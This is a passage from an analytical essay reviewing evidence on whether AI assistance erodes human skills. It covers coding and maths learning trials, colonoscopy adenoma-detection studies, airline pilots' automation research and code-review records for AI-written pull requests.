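People who asked for explanations did about as well as people without AI, or better. But people chose how to use the assistant, so this doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning. A developer who was lost from the start may have kept asking it to fix her code, and she might have scored badly without AI too. The groups are also tiny, and Engineer's Codex, a newsletter that criticises the study, points out that the highest score comes from two people. A better test would give randomly chosen developers an assistant that explains but won't write code.

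Another of the newsletter's objections is that the quiz favoured the group without AI because it didn't test writing code, where AI helps most. I don't find this convincing, because nobody could use AI on the quiz, and people who had let an assistant write their code would not obviously have done better if asked to write some themselves. The newsletter's stronger objection is that the quiz measured what people had absorbed from a short tutorial a few minutes earlier, which is very different from a professional skill. The AI users understood less about Trio than they might have, but the study gives no reason to think they had become worse programmers.

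In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Without these changes, the "no AI" group would have included many AI users, and the experiment would probably have understated the difference between the groups.

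### Mathematics with answers or hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial in schools. Nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics in three groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. One group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only traditional resources such as textbooks. The practice sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the same trial.

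During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On an exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. Bastani and colleagues think that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". (Their 17% is relative to the textbook group's exam score. On that scale, the gap between Shen and Tamkin's two groups of developers would be about 25%.)

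The textbook group had the lowest practice scores, but practice scores were a misleading guide to exam performance. Even the GPT Tutor students, who scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice, did no better on the exam. Fan cautions that the trial suggests, but doesn't establish, that hints can prevent the harm, since a trial may fail to detect a small harm.

Adults seem to show a similar pattern after only a few minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with online participants. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems. Half had a GPT-5-based assistant that had the problems and solutions in advance, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. People who had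 used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. The exclusion therefore removed more weak performers from the group without AI, where 120 of 163 people remained, than from the AI group, where 185 of 191 did.

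In the second experiment, the researchers selected participants using a pretest taken without AI. They gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups saw the screen change. Participants solved 71% of the final problems after using AI and 77% without it (*p* = 0.019), a gap of 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first experiment. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the group that had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the group without AI answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

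A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so some of the difference in scores comes from people giving up. They lost no money by skipping, because pay didn't depend on getting problems right. If we count only the problems people attempted, the gap is 12 points instead of 17 in the first experiment, 4 instead of 6 in the second, and 7 instead of 13 in the third. This separates effort from ability only roughly, because people tend to skip the problems they would get wrong. But a test of lost skill should record both skipped problems and wrong answers, since encouragement might help someone who gave up and won't do much for someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions.

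In the second experiment, the people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had ignored the AI solved 89%, well above the 77% for people who never had it. Ignoring an assistant can't have taught people fractions, so this group was probably already better at them, or more motivated, and three easy pretest problems couldn't reveal the difference. The same kind of difference may explain part of the gap between people who wanted answers and people who wanted hints, so that gap is not clear evidence that hints are better.

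### Charging people for help

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to change how much people relied on AI by varying how many points they lost for each request for help. The 124 participants solved puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, spent 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned conditions, and then worked alone again. In two of the conditions, they could ask a simulated AI to reveal the correct position of one object. They earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost 0.1 points per request in one of these conditions and 0.18 in the other. The main score, which Wu and colleagues call the reward rate, was the number of correctly placed objects per minute.

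| Condition | People | Rise in reward rate, first to last phase | Time per puzzle in last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Costly AI | 39 | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap AI | 43 | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

The gains fall in the order we would expect if easy help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap AI and no AI was significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would give a *p* of about 0.2. Even the effect of price on the number of requests was significant only at the same level in a one-sided test, and 33 of the 82 people who could buy help never did. All three groups improved and finished equally accurate, but people who had had cheap AI were slower.

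Wu and colleagues also used people's performance in the middle phase to predict how well they would do alone. On average, the predictions were 0.22 objects per minute too high for people who had used AI and 0.15 too low for the others. A manager who judges an engineer's unaided ability from the work she does with an agent would probably overestimate it too.

The study measures "solo share", the fraction of the time on each puzzle that a person works before asking for help. In a statistical model, people who put more effort into solving puzzles independently improved more. Once the model accounted for that effort and for initial ability, the number of requests was not associated with improvement. Counting requests measures reliance, but in this study it would have missed the behaviour associated with learning. The study did not assign effort at random, though, and people who enjoy puzzles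 may both try longer and improve faster.

### Essays and brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, is weaker evidence about lost skill. According to a summary by Jolakoski and colleagues, 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months, either with a language model, with a search engine or unaided. People who used the language model were worse at quoting from their essays immediately afterwards, and recordings of their brains' electrical activity showed less connectivity between regions as they wrote. Later, 18 volunteers switched conditions.

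The first three sessions didn't take the AI away from anyone. Someone who lets a chatbot write a sentence has little reason to remember it, so poor recall doesn't show that she has become worse at writing. The later session is more relevant, because people who were used to the language model had to write without it. But it had only 18 people, divided between those who lost the AI and those who gained it, which is too few to measure anything but a very large effect. They also chose to come back, so they may have differed from those who didn't.

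Liu and colleagues also criticise small samples, including Shen and Tamkin's. Jolakoski and colleagues write that the findings concern behaviour and brain activity during the task and don't establish permanent brain damage. Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* compares the structure of the two studies and asks whether such research proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers assume. I trust Shen and Tamkin's study more on this question because all 52 of their developers took the same test without AI.

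### AI that improves unaided results

In some trials, people who learned with AI later did better on tests without it than people who had learned without AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay, with or without ordinary AI tools, in supervised, in-person sessions. The students took tests without AI immediately afterward and again a week later. A session without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations. Access to AI added roughly a quarter of that gain, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. A smaller advantage remained after a week.

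The students with AI didn't rate their own knowledge any higher, so a survey would have missed the benefit. They were also more likely to break the rules on the first test. When Contractor and Reyes exclude the rule-breakers, the effect falls to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on the method. Excluding people after they have been randomly assigned can make the groups less comparable, as it did in Liu and colleagues' first experiment.

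Contractor and Reyes's students may have gained while Shen and Tamkin's developers did worse because the tasks encouraged different uses of AI. The developers had to get code working quickly, which an assistant could do for them, while the students had to understand new material, which an AI could help explain. Fan reports that the gains went mostly to students who used AI to explain concepts, and that those who had it generate text lost their gains once the AI was taken away, though these students, too, had chosen how to use it.

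Other trials tested help that leaves the work to the learner. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those with no help improved by 1.85%. No help is a weak comparison, but the gains from ChatGPT's help were also at least statistically level with those from help written by human tutors. Fan also describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the qualities measured.

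A trial with patent lawyers comes closest to testing an established skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises the three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues. AI improved the lawyers' drafts while they had it. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who hadn't, but their scores were more often either good or poor. Autor and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

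The senior lawyers' result counts against the idea that a few months of using AI must weaken an expert's skill. The juniors' result shows how averages can mislead, since a firm that compared only the juniors' average scores would conclude that AI had made no difference.

### Whether the loss lasts

The experiments that found harm were mostly short. Participants in Liu and colleagues' trials spent about 15 minutes in total, and Shen and Tamkin's developers had their assistant for at most 35 minutes. We can't estimate the harm from a year of use by multiplying these effects by the number of working days. The harm might accumulate, as Liu and colleagues fear, or people might learn after a few bad experiences to use AI in ways that teach them more.

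Fan cites a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with unrestricted access to a chatbot or by traditional means. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. This suggests the gap can last for weeks, though it probably reflects material that people never learned properly.

When the test follows immediately, some of the gap may come from losing the AI suddenly. By the final problems in Liu and colleagues' first experiment, people without AI had already done 12 problems by hand, while many of those who had AI were only starting to work that way. With the sidebar in the later experiments, both groups lost something from the screen, but a list of solutions people have already seen is much easier to give up than an assistant that answers every question. Researchers could let everyone warm up on a few unscored problems, or test them the next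 morning. If the gap then disappeared, disruption had caused most of it.

For the engineer in an outage, though, the disruption is part of the problem. The agent may stop working without warning, and she won't get practice problems before she has to work without it. A test given immediately after the AI is removed imitates that situation reasonably well, but her employer can't tell from it whether she has lost a skill.

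None of these tests shows how quickly people could catch up. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much he remembered of a list by how much less time he needed to learn it again. Researchers could measure skills in the same way:

savings = 1 − (time to relearn ÷ time to learn the first time)

Suppose the engineer from the refund service originally needed 20 days of practice to trace faults reliably. After a year of working with agents, she fails a fault-tracing test, but two days of practice bring her back to her old standard, a savings of 90%. Her junior colleague, who never learned the skill, fails the same test just as badly and needs the full 20 days. So relearning time can distinguish deskilling from never-skilling even if nobody tested either of them before the agents arrived.

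The speed of recovery also matters for deciding what to do. If engineers can recover a skill in two days, the company can let it fade and schedule practice before it switches agents off for planned work. If recovery takes months, the company needs to maintain the skill, or at least keep someone on staff who has it. Even two days is too long when customers are being paid twice, so the company would need to know both how well people do in the first hour and how fast they recover. Shen and Tamkin, Liu and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all stopped after the unaided test, so their results don't show whether the gap would close in an afternoon or take a year.

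Some of the skills may not be worth keeping. Hardly anyone needs to multiply fractions by hand at work, and a developer can look up the syntax of a library she uses twice a year. Liu and colleagues reply that people need fractions to learn algebra, which is a good argument for children but a weaker one for the adults they tested. The case for keeping debugging skills is stronger, because someone who approves an agent's code has to recognise when it is wrong. But knowing how a program can fail may be more useful for this than knowing the details of Trio. An experimenter could test this by planting errors in an agent's code and seeing whether the people who scored well on the quiz catch more of them.

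## Skills in working practice before and after AI

Those experiments mostly tested learners, over minutes or weeks. To find out whether AI weakens a skill professionals already have, researchers need a job with scores for unaided work from both before and after AI arrived. Colonoscopy is the best-measured example. A doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and slowly withdraws it, looking for growths in the lining called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer if not removed. AI systems analyse the live video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

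Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) note in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* that patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to die of colorectal cancer after a colonoscopy. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas.

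A doctor gets the same credit for finding one adenoma in a patient as for finding three, and the rate also depends on who the patients are. If *a* is the share of patients who have an adenoma, and *s* is the share of those patients in whom the doctor finds at least one, then

detection rate = *a* × *s*

Only *s*, the share of patients with adenomas in whom the doctor finds one, measures the doctor's performance. If 40% of patients have an adenoma, a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% could mean that *s* fell from 71% to 56%. But the detection rate would fall by the same amount if *s* stayed at 71% and the share of patients with adenomas dropped from 40% to about 32%.

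### Detection at four Polish centres

Those two rates come from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres installed AI in late 2021 for a trial in which the system switched itself on or off depending on the date, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before and the three months after the AI arrived. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after that, to give doctors time to get used to the AI.

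Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI. A claim of deskilling needs an earlier measurement, and this comparison has one because every doctor in it worked in both periods. The literature search for *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that doctors had lost unaided skill after using AI.

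### Other explanations for the fall

In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of anything else that changed at the same time can look like effects of AI, a problem called confounding. Several other things changed in Poland that winter.

The patients differed between the two periods. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised the detection rate, since men have more adenomas. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered the rate. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the estimate, but the adjustment grouped ages only as under 60 or 60 and over, so it couldn't correct for a shift from 75-year-olds to 62-year-olds. The researchers also didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy, and the chance of an adenoma can vary greatly with the reason.

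The doctors' schedules changed as well. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons from their waiting lists. The number of these colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Patients who had been waiting may have differed from earlier ones in ways that nobody recorded. The doctors may also have hurried, though it isn't clear that they were busier overall, because the 795 doesn't include the screening colonoscopies they did before. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time (how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel on the way out), which would have helped to settle this.

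The results with AI are a further reason for doubt. In the same three months, doctors at the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients they examined with AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points on average. If only the AI had changed, we would expect a rate well above the old 28.4%. The rate was instead three points lower, although a gap of that size could be chance. Across all patients in the second period, with and without AI, doctors found adenomas in 24.0%.

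The doctors may have become so much worse at finding adenomas that AI couldn't make up for it. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and suggest that randomized trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because exposure to it has weakened the doctors in the comparison group, who work without it. Alternatively, fewer of the patients may have had adenomas, which would lower the detection rates both with and without AI. The second explanation is simpler if AI helps as much as the trials found. But many studies of ordinary practice have found no benefit from AI, and if it did little in these centres too, a decline in the doctors' skill would also have lowered both rates.

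Assigning AI by date doesn't resolve this. It should make the patients on days with AI similar to those on days without it, provided nobody booked appointments with the schedule in mind. But it doesn't make either group more similar to the previous autumn's patients, who all had colonoscopies without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons. This is a fair point about skill, but patients and working conditions can change quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* also mentions the season as a possible explanation. A comparison group of centres without AI would have shown how much detection rates changed anyway. Dominitz and colleagues had such a group because they gave AI to randomly selected hospitals for US military veterans. The study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies, according to *AI colonoscopy tool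 boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a news item from the American Gastroenterological Association. Detection rose by 4 points at the hospitals with AI and fell slightly at the others, where the doctors' use of AI could not have caused the fall.

The Polish decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose decline could easily be due to chance. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, fell by 12 points, while the centre with the lowest, 21.7%, fell by less than one. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, where unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That can explain why the highest centre fell furthest, but not why the average fell, unless results across all the centres were unusually high by chance that autumn. Still, if most of the fall came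 from a few doctors, something local may have caused it, such as a change in one centre's patients.

### No clear change in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six of the doctors were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven were less experienced, having done between 100 and 1,000. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

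The experienced doctors' detection rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. None of the changes was statistically significant.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| What counts as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When doctors worked without AI | On days between those with AI | After the AI had gone |
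| Unaided colonoscopies, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| Detection rate, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The similar starting rates are a coincidence, because the two teams counted different things. In Norway, doctors estimated each polyp's size against an instrument and didn't need a pathologist's report, so a 4 mm polyp mistaken for a 5 mm one still counted. The measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial in which the gain from AI was concentrated in small adenomas, including those of 5 mm or less. If doctors who are used to AI start to overlook mainly tiny polyps, the Norwegian measure would miss much of the decline. The missed part would matter least to patients, though, because very small polyps seldom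 become malignant.

The Norwegian study had more colonoscopies but far fewer experienced doctors. If we ignore differences between doctors, it had nearly a nine in ten chance of detecting a six-point fall in the experienced group, but a poor chance of detecting a two-point fall. With only six doctors, the result also depends heavily on which doctors took part, and detection rates rose for three of them and fell for the other three. Pedersen and colleagues describe these doctors as having "upskilled" or "deskilled", which is too strong because individual rates can change considerably by chance. For a doctor who does 100 colonoscopies in each phase and finds polyps in about 30% of them, the rate has to move by roughly 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

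The Norwegian study does not refute the Polish one. The intervals for their odds ratios overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so both studies are compatible with an odds ratio of 0.8, which would lower a rate of 28.4% to about 24%. A direct comparison of the two ratios gives a *p*-value of about 0.07 for the difference, so chance could account for much of the disagreement. This comparison is rough because the Polish ratio adjusts for the patients' characteristics, while the Norwegian one adjusts only for which doctor did the colonoscopy.

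Both results could also be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, so on a day without it they may still have been half expecting a box to appear. The Norwegian doctors knew the AI was gone for good, and did many of their colonoscopies weeks or months after its removal. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary. They could check this in their own data by comparing each doctor's first 30 colonoscopies after the removal with the last 30. A dip that quickly disappears would suggest a lapse of attention or slight rustiness, either of which would need a different remedy from a lost skill.

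The Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the AI too little to lose any skill. They had to switch it on themselves, and the experienced ones found no more polyps with it than without it. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Most of those late in their careers had stopped using the AI because its false alarms distracted them, and none of the 13 relied on it alone to find polyps. A doctor who ignores the AI gets as much practice at looking for polyps as before. This makes the Polish result surprising, because those doctors had 28 years of experience on average and could have paid the AI little attention, even though it came on automatically.

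The less experienced Norwegian doctors did benefit. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, and was 36.3% after its removal. But in the statistical model, which compares each doctor with himself or herself, the odds ratio between the first phase and the last was 1.03, which is almost no difference. The raw average was higher in the last phase partly because three doctors with below-average rates did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in it, so they counted for less. An average can therefore rise or fall when no individual has changed. A company that compares its engineers before and after adopting agents could mistake such a rise for a gain in skill if its weaker engineers had moved to another team.

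### Longer exposure and training with AI

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, followed doctors from 2021 to 2023 at a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The study analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that those in rooms with and without AI were similar. The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a rate of 25% or more improved even without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

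Three years is a much more realistic exposure than three months, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve for other reasons over that time. If they would have improved more without AI, a steady or rising rate could hide some harm. The matching accounts for differences between patients but doesn't provide a comparison group of doctors who never had the AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, finds the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

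The best-known result on never-skilling, the worry that trainees who use AI will never acquire a skill themselves, is positive. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. All six had to do at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor did afterwards without AI, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%).

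With 6,000 patients, the confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection is narrow, at 2.9 to 7.6 points. But it measures the uncertainty about these six doctors and is little guide to doctors in general, whose detection rates vary widely. In the first phase of the Norwegian study, the experienced doctors' rates ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%. Even if all three doctors trained with AI had outperformed the other three, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in 20. The six-doctor study was also retrospective, so the three who trained with AI may have had better teachers or been more careful to begin with.

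The doctors who had trained with AI spent about a minute longer withdrawing the camera, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of the colonoscopies. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training taught these doctors to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. If so, AI gave them a useful habit but may not have made them better at recognising an adenoma on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pools five randomized trials, found that AI helps such endoscopists while they use it. It concludes that the priority for research is their unaided performance after training.

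### Pilots' manual and cognitive skills

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors, and researchers can test them all on the same simulated flight, which avoids the problem of changing patients. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use and graded different skills separately.

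The pilots had mostly kept their skill at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the map display, some lost track of where the aircraft was or which navigational step came next, and some failed to recognise that an instrument had broken. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

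Most of the pilots would have passed a test of handling alone, but they were weaker at keeping track of their position without a map. This is nearly the reverse of the usual fear that pilots will forget how to handle the controls. Similarly, the engineer might stay fluent in writing code but lose track of what the refund service is doing. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, however, so their results don't show whether the weaker skills had declined. Keeping track of position without a map may always have been the harder task.

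Manual skill can decline too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator and measured how far they strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots strayed further than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The two studies can both be right, because a pilot can fly less precisely than she used to and still fly well enough to get a good grade.

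*Flying the Needles* is good evidence that a manual skill fades without recent practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite it as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills, but it supports that claim less directly, because automation is only one of the things that reduce practice. Long-haul pilots make fewer flights a month than short-haul pilots, and so fewer landings, and would get less practice even if neither group had an autopilot. Airline pilots also have to pass regular simulator checks, which may preserve the tested skills better than the rest.

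### Attention, effort or skill

Nobody measured the Polish doctors' skills separately, so even if AI caused their detection rate to fall, we don't know what changed. They may have watched the screen less closely, withdrawn the scope too quickly, or become worse at recognising an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues describe doctors becoming "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without AI, which is closer to a loss of attention and effort than to the decline in skill their title suggests.

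In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less over the screen when AI was on, which fits the idea that doctors wait for the AI's boxes. But the experiment recorded eye movements only while doctors had the AI, and the fall in detection happened on days when they didn't. Their eye movements would have to be recorded on those days too, to see whether the habit carries over.

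In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may have moved their effort elsewhere. If an AI reliably spots polyps, a doctor might spend less time scanning each image and more on exposing the folds of the bowel or deciding what to do about a polyp. They call this "skill reallocation" and say it becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors got better at anything. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own study "hypothesis-generating".

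Researchers could separate these explanations by finding out why doctors miss adenomas. An adenoma may never come into view, or it may appear on the screen without the doctor recognising it. A second colonoscopy straight after the first would reveal adenomas that the first doctor had missed, and a reviewer could check the first video to see whether they had been visible. If most had stayed out of view, the doctor needs to inspect the bowel more slowly or handle the camera better. If they had been visible, the researchers could later show the doctor short clips and ask which contain an adenoma. A doctor who picks them out easily in the clips probably wasn't paying enough attention during the colonoscopy, while one who still can't see them has trouble recognising adenomas.

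Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI as separate indicators and schedule regular practice with the AI off. Budzyń and colleagues want randomized crossover trials, which would largely rule out changes in the patients as the cause of any change in performance. Under either proposal, a hospital would still need to study how its doctors miss lesions to know whether to give them more time for each colonoscopy, shorter sessions or retraining.

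## Signs of understanding in work records

Few employers could run a study like the ones on colonoscopy, but most software companies already hold years of records of how their engineers work. A version-control program, usually Git, stores every change to the code with its date and the name of whoever submitted it. Sites such as GitHub also store colleagues' comments on each change. These records cover everyone and cost little to collect. Because they go back to before agents arrived, they also provide a baseline that a test given today can't. But they record behaviour, and how much a behaviour reveals about understanding can change when AI writes the code.

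Engineers usually propose a change as a pull request, a set of edits to merge into the shared code. In code review, a colleague reads the edits, comments on particular lines, and then approves the pull request or asks for changes. Bodkin and colleagues cite research in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty, and other research in which participation in review predicted the quality of the released software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes review as a way to pass on knowledge as well as to catch defects. If the engineer from the refund service had written the queue herself and a colleague had reviewed it, two people would have known about it.

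When an agent writes code, review may be the only time anyone reads it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that reviews and approvals assume an author whom colleagues can question later, but once an agent's session ends, there is nobody to ask. Skipping a review is therefore more likely than before to leave nobody who understands the code.

### Reviews and comments in open-source AI projects

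Bodkin and colleagues collected review records from the public projects of 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They identified AI-written pull requests by traces such as a "Generated with Claude Code" line, which appeared in about 17% of pull requests by the end of the second period. The true share of AI-written pull requests is higher because many tools leave no trace.

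A person other than the author reviewed close to 80% of the merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI, both in early 2024 and in 2026. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But weighting projects by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests removes that gap. In June 2026, for example, weighting by pull requests gave 71% for AI-written pull requests and 79% for the rest, while weighting by contributors gave 78% for both. So a few projects that merge a lot of AI-written code with little review probably account for the gap, and reviewers elsewhere don't seem to skip AI-written changes more often than other changes.

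The review rate was much lower for 42 high-volume accounts, which Bodkin and colleagues call "fleet operators" because the accounts use automation to submit pull requests in bulk. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024 and fewer than 30% from February 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the rate fell less, to around 40%. Some of the lack of review may be harmless, since a script that updates version numbers hundreds of times a quarter needs little review, but Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume alone and didn't classify what they submitted.

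These high-volume accounts produced 5% of merged pull requests in early 2024 and 15% in the spring of 2026, which affects the overall review rate. The published counts imply that people reviewed 76% of all merged pull requests in early 2024 and 68% in June 2026. Without the high-volume accounts, the figure is 77% in both periods.

Comments fell more sharply. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-written changes as they had on ordinary changes in early 2024. On changes without signs of AI, they wrote 46% as many. Bodkin and colleagues say this suggests that reviewers were less attentive.

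Over the same period, however, the median amount of code submitted per quarter among 337 regular contributors rose to 2.83 times its earlier level. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, comments per thousand lines would have fallen to about 35% of the earlier level. The measured ratio fell to 36% for AI-written changes and 46% for the rest, so the growth in code alone could explain the drop.

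This check is rough because the 183% figure is for 337 people, while the comment ratio covers everyone outside the high-volume accounts. A better check is the number of comments, which we can calculate from Bodkin and colleagues' published monthly figures.

| Merged and reviewed pull requests, without the high-volume accounts | January to March 2024 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 37,165 | 94,601 |
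| Comments on particular lines | about 53,900 | about 107,700 |
| Lines changed | 13.6 million | 59.2 million |
| Comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.14 |
| Lines per pull request | 366 | 626 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 |

Reviewers wrote twice as many comments in total, partly because the later data include more projects, but about a fifth fewer per pull request. If pull requests had stayed as short as in 2024, the ratio would have fallen to 78% of its old level instead of 46%, so longer pull requests account for most of the fall. Length also explains why AI-written changes have the lowest ratio. In the spring of 2026, they received slightly more comments each than other changes (1.18 against 1.13) but were longer (758 lines against 597).

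A longer change gives a reviewer more to understand, so the figures suggest that human discussion hasn't grown as fast as the code. They are weaker evidence that people read less carefully. The line counts include generated files and code copied from other projects, which reviewers have little reason to discuss. An AI may also have already corrected small mistakes that reviewers would otherwise have pointed out. And the comment counts leave out anyone who reads without commenting, including the engineer who asked the agent for the change and may have studied every line before submitting it under her own name.

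### Five families of proxies

Review records may become less useful if companies replace line-by-line review with other ways of checking. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose five families of proxies, most of which rely on transcripts of people's sessions with agents.

| Proxy | What to look for | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | How concrete people's instructions are, and whether they keep them up to date | Another AI may have written a detailed specification |
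| Interaction depth | Whether people question the agent, investigate and change its course | Someone who knows the service well may have little to ask |
| Inspection | How often and how long people look at the agent's output | A file can stay open while the engineer is at lunch |
| Documentation | How complete and accurate the documents are, and how much people revise them | Accurate documents may have no readers |
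| Review | How often and how quickly people review agents' code, and how much they comment | A good change may need no comments |

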